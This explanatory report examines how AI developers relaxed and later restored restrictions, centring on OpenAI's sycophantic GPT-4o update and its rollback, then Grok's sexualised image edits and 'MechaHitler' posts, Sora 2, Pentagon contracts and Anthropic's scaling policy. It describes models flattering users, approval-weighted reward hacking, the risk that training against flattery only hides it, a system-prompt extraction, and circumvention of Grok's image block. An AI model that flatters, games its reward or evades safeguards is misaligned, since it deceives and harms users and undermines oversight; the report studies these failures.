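Complaints started right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes more worrying examples. When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.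 Users chose which replies to post, so these examples don't show how common such answers were.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. Free users got the earlier version back before paying users, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. The flattering version had been fully deployed for about three days when OpenAI began removing it.

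A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the new system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his copy, which includes the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old prompt may have contributed to the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

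Willison thought the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback was complete. But OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for the model that later replaced GPT-4o, that it had also adjusted the prompt for the version that remained in production. If so, users got the older model with newer instructions, which was not exactly what they had before the update, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. OpenAI considers system prompts a weaker influence than post-training.

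### How approval came to outweigh honesty

The problem arose during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards behaviour that raises the weighted total of those signals, including behaviour nobody intended.

OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but two signals and some invented numbers are enough to show how a good signal can lose its influence. Let w be the weight on user approval, and let the primary signal take the rest:

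total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If w, the weight on approval, is 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Once w passes 0.375, training reinforces the flattering answer even though the primary scores haven't changed.

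OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the model's primary reward signal. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records that the user liked an answer at the time, and people sometimes prefer agreement to correction. In its first post on the rollback, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

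It is somewhat unclear how new OpenAI's use of the ratings was. Willison was surprised that the company appeared to be using them this way for the first time, because it had collected them for a couple of years. But the first post describes such ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models. Perhaps the company had used them before in another form or with less weight.

The update also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially thought that they may have made the model sycophantic only when combined. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the episode as an example of a failure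 whose cause was not obvious even to the developer.

Employees explained it more simply to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. The two accounts are consistent, but both come from inside the company. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

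Uncertainty about what caused the flattery did not slow the rollback, because OpenAI could replace the whole update. It needed to know the cause only if it wanted the next version to keep the useful changes without the flattery.

### Why the checks let it through

Alongside its automated evaluations, hands-on testing and A/B test, OpenAI ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Flattery differs because the user may mean well and enjoy the answer. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch, and it had no launch test for sycophancy.

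The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH then stood out in the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

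Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had come from consumer technology companies, and his team treated the rate at which people returned as an important measure. But OpenAI had reason to doubt that more use was always good for users. In late 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed anyone, but it does make it unclear whether a rise in daily visits is a good sign.

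Some OpenAI testers who talked to HH in sessions the company calls "vibe checks" said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the people in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how much the testers knew. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if OpenAI meant only that nobody had told testers to look for it. But if staff had identified the problem by name before the launch, the company knowingly took a risk, and "unintended" is a rather generous description.

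OpenAI wanted answers that users preferred and a product they returned to more often. The update brought both, along with more flattery, which there is no sign anyone at OpenAI wanted. Withdrawing the update meant giving up those gains, but they were only a few days old, and complaints were already damaging the company's reputation.

A shortage of testing time may have contributed. The Georgetown brief cites a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. With more time, OpenAI might have considered the testers' doubts more carefully, but running the same automated tests for longer would still have missed the problem. A test for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022.

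### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users they now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. It had released that version, which staff called GG, in late March. On the Sunday when he promised fixes, Altman had said on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG.

OpenAI rolled back no further than GG because earlier models were worse at mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore returned to a model that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, already flattered users too much.

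Other signs suggested that the trouble had begun before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour. Since GG came out late that month, some of these people had probably been using an even earlier version. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes complaints about growing sycophancy that built up over about ten days and rose steeply after the April update. OpenAI's monitoring would have been slow to detect such a gradual change, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

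HH was easier to notice because the model's answers got worse all at once. Users could compare Friday's answers with Thursday's, and the results were funny enough to share. The slower drift drew emails and scattered complaints for weeks but did not lead to a rollback. A deliberate relaxation of restrictions could be similarly hard to notice, because a developer may well introduce it in small steps, each of which looks acceptable beside the one before.

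The decision to stop at GG is the most useful evidence in the case. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it lost a version that was less than a week old. It could have gone back further than GG, since according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it offers developers a fixed copy of GPT-4o from November 2024. It stopped at GG because withdrawing that version too would have meant losing improvements it valued.

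OpenAI's choice was defensible. GG seems to have been considerably milder than HH, and people who used it for coding or science would have noticed its loss. Returning to a model several months old might also have brought back old faults. Still, someone who wants to restore a dropped restriction will usually face the same problem, because developers ship changes in manner, safety and ability together, and a rollback reverses them all. The alternative is to train the newer model again with the old limit restored, which takes much longer.

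Outsiders can't easily measure how much flattery the rollback removed. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to release the version then in ChatGPT as a fixed, dated model for developers, but it had not done so when *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* appeared in August 2026. The newest such model was still the one from November 2024. Researchers therefore lack stable public copies of GG and HH to compare, and neither of OpenAI's posts gives a sycophancy score for either version.

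### Harms reported in the press and in lawsuits

The choice of baseline matters more if flattery did serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025, filed one of them that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to him but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

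These allegations and individual histories don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. With hundreds of millions of users, some people would have had a breakdown while using it regardless of what it said. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is a separate weakness from flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe harm throughout the spring and summer of 2025, but HH, the withdrawn update, was in use for less than a week. If sycophancy contributed to this harm, most of that contribution must have come from GG and other versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI left in place. The rollback would then have ended the most embarrassing behaviour but let the more harmful behaviour continue.

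### Outside checks after the rollback

The first public checks were informal. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It replied that there could be ways to explore the idea metaphorically, but that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. Grok, Elon Musk's xAI chatbot, began its answer with "Nah". ChatGPT was factually correct, though it politely entertained the idea first, and one question to each chatbot is only anecdotal evidence. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything and argued that the flattery was becoming dangerous.

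Steven Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May, Adler (2025) agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have revealed. He worried that preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than developers can currently manage. Developers can easily add a missing test, but they still need to know how to respond to a bad result.

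Before the rollback, he had told Goldman that training a model not to flatter may instead teach it to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told her that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

OpenAI's Model Spec suggests a stricter test than CNN's. It requires that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question. A tester could ask a few hundred factual questions neutrally, ask them again with the user leaning towards a wrong answer, and count how often the model's answer changes. Running this on HH, GG and the November 2024 version, all with the same system prompt, would show how much of the problem the rollback fixed. OpenAI could presumably do this, since it made all three models.

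### What GPT-5 changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 101 days after the rollback began. The April update had added a training signal that rewarded approval. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained directly against sycophancy by scoring the model's answers in conversations resembling those in ChatGPT and using the score as a reward signal.

OpenAI then compared the new models with the most recent GPT-4o, which was either GG or a later version. In the main test, where a lower score is better, each model responded to a fixed set of messages that might provoke a flattering answer.

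| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 64% lower |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | 72% lower |

OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests with real users. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The company called these measurements preliminary.

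If the scores are right, the GPT-4o that users had in the summer was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, which replaced it. OpenAI needed about a day to remove the April update, but more than three months to release something much better than the version it restored. GPT-5 was a major launch with many other aims, so the wait, like Gemini's six-month pause, doesn't cleanly measure how long the repair took.

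The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score and then reported lower sycophancy scores. If both relied on similar judgements, the model may partly have learned to avoid what the scoring detects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this worry in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He considers subtler flattery a large short-term improvement, but thinks that training against one visible symptom won't work in the long term and could make the problem harder to notice. Later in the series, he judged that GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn't great".

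Outside tests of GPT-5 were fairly favourable, though they covered mental health more than flattery. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Dr Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 did less well when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

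### What became of the promised reforms

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in its two posts, some of them vague. It kept the clearest one, to test for sycophancy before launches. The GPT-5 system card has a section on sycophancy, and OpenAI has since cited such tests for smaller changes. When it made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal, it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A developer who quoted the announcement in a forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. OpenAI had described touches like "Good question" as genuine and "not flattery", so its tests may not have measured what users objected to.

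That announcement also fits OpenAI's promise to tell users about even subtle updates. The company had admitted that its release notes for the April update didn't say enough.

OpenAI's most important promise for future launches is harder to check. The company said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Applying this rule to the testers' doubts would have stopped HH. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's new personalities "meet or exceed our bar" on internal sycophancy tests, which suggests that it has a minimum standard. But the sycophancy section of the system card doesn't specify what score would stop a release. Outsiders would learn most from a case where a model did well with users but failed the sycophancy test and wasn't released, though a company has little reason to publicise one.

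OpenAI also extended its tests beyond flattery. At the time of the rollback, it was researching emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the chatbot, but it did not use this work in launch decisions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October that the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported, again from its own measurements, that the update cut responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It also added evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance.

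OpenAI gave users the choice of personalities it had promised, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". It had planned an opt-in trial phase only for "some cases", so it could skip the trial at any given launch without breaking its promise.

OpenAI seems to have done more than restore the old model. It built a test it had lacked and trained a model that scored much better on it. It was less certain that the stricter limit would last, because some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back for paying users in August, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that on 14 October the company announced a version of ChatGPT that could again act like a friend if users wanted it to.

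That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo he linked to included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits had also made HH look like the best candidate in April. A sycophancy test would make OpenAI less likely to release a model like HH by accident, but the company would still have a commercial reason to knowingly accept somewhat more flattery.

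## Restrictions loosened on purpose and what became of them

The Bing Chat, Gemini and GPT-4o episodes all began with behaviour the developer did not want. Cases where developers loosened restrictions on purpose are more useful for finding out whether they later restore them. Eight such decisions between January 2024 and February 2026 left enough of a public record to follow. Three still stand. The other five were reversed in some way, but few of those reversals look much like a return to the earlier restriction.

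Some restrictions are too strict, so a developer that loosens one may have no good reason to restore it. To judge whether an unreversed change was a mistake, readers need to consider the company's own reasons as well as the outcome.

### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

Elon Musk's xAI offers Grok as a separate app and inside X, his social network. In the summer of 2025, xAI gave Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Just before Christmas, it added a button that let users alter any image on X, Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports. Users soon asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the resulting images spread across X.

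The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 270,000 a day, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of whom appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% looked 18 or younger, but this figure is rough because Google's Gemini model judged age from the pictures.

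xAI didn't treat this as an emergency at first. It answered press questions with "legacy media lies", and Musk responded to public figures' concerns with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. When he did defend the technology, he blamed the users who abused it. Meanwhile French ministers complained to prosecutors and the Indian government demanded an explanation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain how it was protecting users.

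X's first limit, in the week before the block, was to restrict image generation and editing through Grok to paying users, Wagner reports in *XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash*. xAI said this would let it hold abusers accountable. That is reasonable to a point, because paying customers are easier to identify, but they could still use Grok to undress strangers in images.

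Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked access to Grok, the Philippines said it would follow, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Late that day, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, even for paying subscribers. X also said it would block Grok from generating such images from scratch in places where they are illegal.

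News reports differed on where the editing rule applied. AP described it as applying only where such edits are illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* described it as worldwide. X's wording fits the worldwide reading better, since it didn't list places where the editing rule applied.

The block came about three weeks after the edit button was introduced and nine days after Ofcom first contacted X. That was slower than the repairs to Gemini and GPT-4o, but quick for a company that had at first mocked the complaints.

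It is less clear that X restored anything. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". If xAI removed them, the block restored part of an earlier limit, but if it never built them, there was no earlier limit to restore. xAI did have written policies against abuse, so perhaps the block is best described as partly enforcing a rule that xAI had written but mostly not applied.

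There is also some doubt about what xAI chose. It clearly wanted a permissive image tool, and there's a reasonable case for one, since adults can make sexual pictures of invented people without harming anybody. Nothing in the public record suggests that it wanted pictures of undressed children, but it had done little to prevent them. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X didn't assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to European regulators, and in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

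### Whether Grok's block held

Nine Reuters reporters tested the block almost at once. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how they gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok the people in the pictures had not consented, and sometimes added that the person was shy or a victim of abuse.

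| Test dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok they would use the picture to degrade the person. Some of the earliest prompts may have reached Grok before the block took full effect, but this can't explain the results of the second batch. The fall from 82% to 67% may not reflect an improvement, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed between the two batches.

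The block did have some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images. X had promised to restrict "the Grok account", but the chatbot itself kept producing them on request. A person whose altered picture no longer appears under her own posts is better off, but someone could still make the same picture in the chatbot and share it elsewhere.

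Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Developers could evidently block these requests with the technology available then. The reporters asked only for non-consensual images of people in revealing clothing, not for full nudity or sex acts.

AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images of people a week after the announcement. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. In a filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

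In October 2026, nine months after the block, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom was then starting to decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December.

At the start of December 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A law firm cited by 444 says the ban can cover ordinary image generators if users can predictably get such images from them and the developer has not built in adequate protection. A ban like this could remain in force even if a company changed its own policy, but enforcement is uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained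 that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

### Two reversals within three days

The Grok image block took weeks. Two other deliberate choices from 2025 ended much faster, and they are better evidence for the optimistic view.

In early July 2025, xAI added a line to the system prompt that Grok used on X, instructing the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI did this deliberately, since Musk had complained for months that Grok was too deferential to mainstream media. Two days later, on 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts, and a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's output. xAI deleted the line on 8 July.

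This case comes about as close as any of these to a developer loosening a restriction on purpose and then quickly restoring it. The earlier prompt still existed, and xAI only had to delete a sentence. But xAI never wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, so it was correcting an unwanted effect of its own choice. OpenAI had similarly had to correct an unwanted effect of rewarding GPT-4o for user approval.

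It is also unclear how much the deleted line contributed to the posts. In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a separate change to the code around the model. It said this change had been active for 16 hours, had reintroduced old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, and had encouraged Grok to echo the posts it was replying to. If this account is right, the repair worked mainly because xAI removed those older instructions as well. The episode did not deter xAI from permissive products in general, since it launched Grok's spicy mode that same summer.

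When OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes short videos, on 30 September 2025, the accompanying app let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. OpenAI did require consent before users could generate likenesses of real people. Users filled the app with familiar cartoon characters, and film studios and talent agencies objected. On 3 October, Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for likenesses.

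The opt-out rule had some logic. Fan fiction is popular, and Altman argued that many rights holders were excited by this new form of it. An opt-out also lets people use works whose owners don't mind but would never get round to giving permission. Copyright owners object that it makes them police a product they did not ask for.

Altman's promise came quickly, after three days. Unlike xAI, OpenAI was changing a rule whose main effect it had expected, since allowing famous characters by default obviously leads to videos of them. But the promise did not guarantee reliable blocking, because a video model can produce a recognisable character without the user naming it. Lui's *Open AI enterre son projet de conversations érotiques avec l'IA* reports that OpenAI shut Sora 2 down in 2026 to save money and computing power for business tools and AI agents, so nobody can now test how long the new default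 would have lasted.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reversed course just as quickly over a contract. In late February 2026, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Hours later, on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that OpenAI said it had secured the same restrictions in a different way.

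Many users didn't believe this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'* describes a "delete ChatGPT" campaign that some of them organised on X and Reddit. More people also began uninstalling the app, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering hostile questions on X.

On Monday evening, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI and the Pentagon would amend their agreement. He conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", but said the company had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome. The company also acknowledged that it had rushed, according to Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

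The new wording, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The clause on bought data is the more useful part, because American agencies can often buy data, such as records of people's movements, that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban, since an agency could come across Americans' data while pursuing some other purpose.

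Altman also said that intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. The National Security Agency, for example, would need a "follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026). The two sides can therefore renegotiate the exclusion later.

If OpenAI's account of the original deal is right, the company never dropped the surveillance limit, and the amendment only made it explicit. If the critics are right, the first version was looser than OpenAI claimed, and protest got it tightened within three days. The original text would show which account is right. Altman's decision to reopen the contract suggests that its wording was at least too weak to reassure anyone, but he would also have had reason to add a redundant sentence to end the protest.

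OpenAI also needed the Pentagon's agreement to change the contract, which it would not need to change a setting on its own servers. On Tuesday the two sides had still not formally signed the new terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The Pentagon had little reason to resist wording it could describe as restating existing law, but it might have been slower to give up something it wanted.

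### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions and, from December, let verified adults have erotic conversations. He described the policy as treating adult users "like adults". He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT strict out of caution about users' mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for people without mental health problems. He thought OpenAI could safely relax the restrictions because it now had better tools for protecting vulnerable users.

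This argument is reasonable, since books and films with sexual content are legal for adults, and a chatbot that refuses to write love scenes frustrates novelists. But it was difficult to tell adults from children. Lui reports that OpenAI's age-checking system had an error rate above 10%. If it mistook minors for adults at that rate, more than 100,000 of every million teenage users would have access to explicit conversations.

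OpenAI missed the December date for its erotic chatbot, postponed it more than once and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Employees had questioned whether it fitted the company's mission, and investors thought it would probably earn too little to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides or illnesses. The company closed Sora 2 at the same time, so saving money was probably a reason too.

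By September 2026, the adult mode still had no launch date and the old limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI never lifted the restriction on erotica, so it had nothing to restore. The case is still good evidence that a developer can drop a relaxation it wanted and had publicly promised. Doing so was probably much easier before launch, because no customer had paid for the feature or built anything on it, and OpenAI could keep the old limits in place while it hesitated.

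### Military use and weapons

The relaxations that have lasted are mostly changes to written policies. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted clearer principles that people could apply in many situations, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure open-source software.

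A ban on all military use seems too broad if it stops a model from finding security holes in software that hospitals also use. Critics worried more about what the change would allow next, and about how much protection a general rule against harm would give when the customer was an army.

OpenAI hasn't restored its ban on military use. In June 2025 it won a one-year defence contract worth up to $200 million, with planned uses that included data analysis and cybersecurity. The February 2026 agreement went further, bringing its models into classified military work. Users protested that OpenAI was training "a war machine" and won extra wording on domestic surveillance, but OpenAI went on working for the military. After two years, the company no longer seemed willing to discuss the ban.

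Google gave up a clearer restriction on 4 February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had published it in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued for the change on the grounds that democracies should lead AI development in an increasingly competitive world, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The new principles still called for human oversight and respect for international law. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and some Google employees objected. The employees pointed out that a promise to respect the law is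 weaker than a promise not to build weapons.

Google has not announced a return to the old pledge. A return would be a good test of whether restrictions can be restored, because the earlier limit was public, specific and in force for nearly seven years. Reinstating the pledge on paper would be easy, but keeping it would be harder because Google would have to turn down defence work that its competitors accept.

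### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which meant the company would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

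Version 3.0 replaced this structure on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research centre GovAI, compare the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and call the new one the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "public goals" as opposed to hard commitments. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances.

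Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It could often no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it hoped. Some of the safeguards in the old policy for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND report describing the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". It could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

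The last of these reasons is the strongest. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway when test results were ambiguous, so the ambiguity weakened its case that others should act more than it weakened the rule. But if the safeguards really are unachievable, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. The revision will seem realistic to anyone who thinks a pause by one careful company achieves little, but people who valued the pledge because it might one day require a sacrifice will think Anthropic dropped it just when it began to matter.

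The blogger Mowshowitz takes roughly the second view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic is giving up on hard barriers to releasing models and relying on arguments it finds reasonable, though he prefers an open change to a quiet breach. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The commenter considers turning an unconditional promise into a conditional one a massive change, and says Anthropic could have written the condition in from the start.

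Several later versions refined the new system without restoring the pledge. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Another update that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the structure of industry recommendations, roadmap and risk reports.

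On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the decision was not a response to any incident. He would extend the delay if Anthropic had not made enough progress by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

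In practice, this overlaps with the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but doesn't fully restore it. It was more than a gesture, since Anthropic accepted what Amodei called costly delays less than two weeks after its stock market debut. But a voluntary pause doesn't show that a company would pause when it didn't want to, which was the purpose of the pledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes stopping or pausing AI development in general as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that building AI safely was impossible. He hopes to formalise the new steps over time, which would be a real restoration if the result obliged Anthropic to stop under conditions it couldn't easily revise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even the standard Anthropic wants others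 to copy is "woefully inadequate".

### Who or what forces a reversal

| Relaxation | Date | Main objectors | Time to reversal | How far the reversal went | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends its ban on military use | January 2024 | Critics of military AI | None | | OpenAI holds military contracts |
| Google drops its weapons pledge | February 2025 | Rights groups, some staff | None | | Google has announced no return |
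| xAI tells Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims | July 2025 | Anti-Defamation League, a Turkish court | 2 days | xAI deleted the line | xAI went on to launch spicy mode |
| Sora 2 uses copyrighted characters by default | September 2025 | Studios, talent agencies | 3 days | OpenAI promised owners more control | OpenAI has closed Sora 2 |
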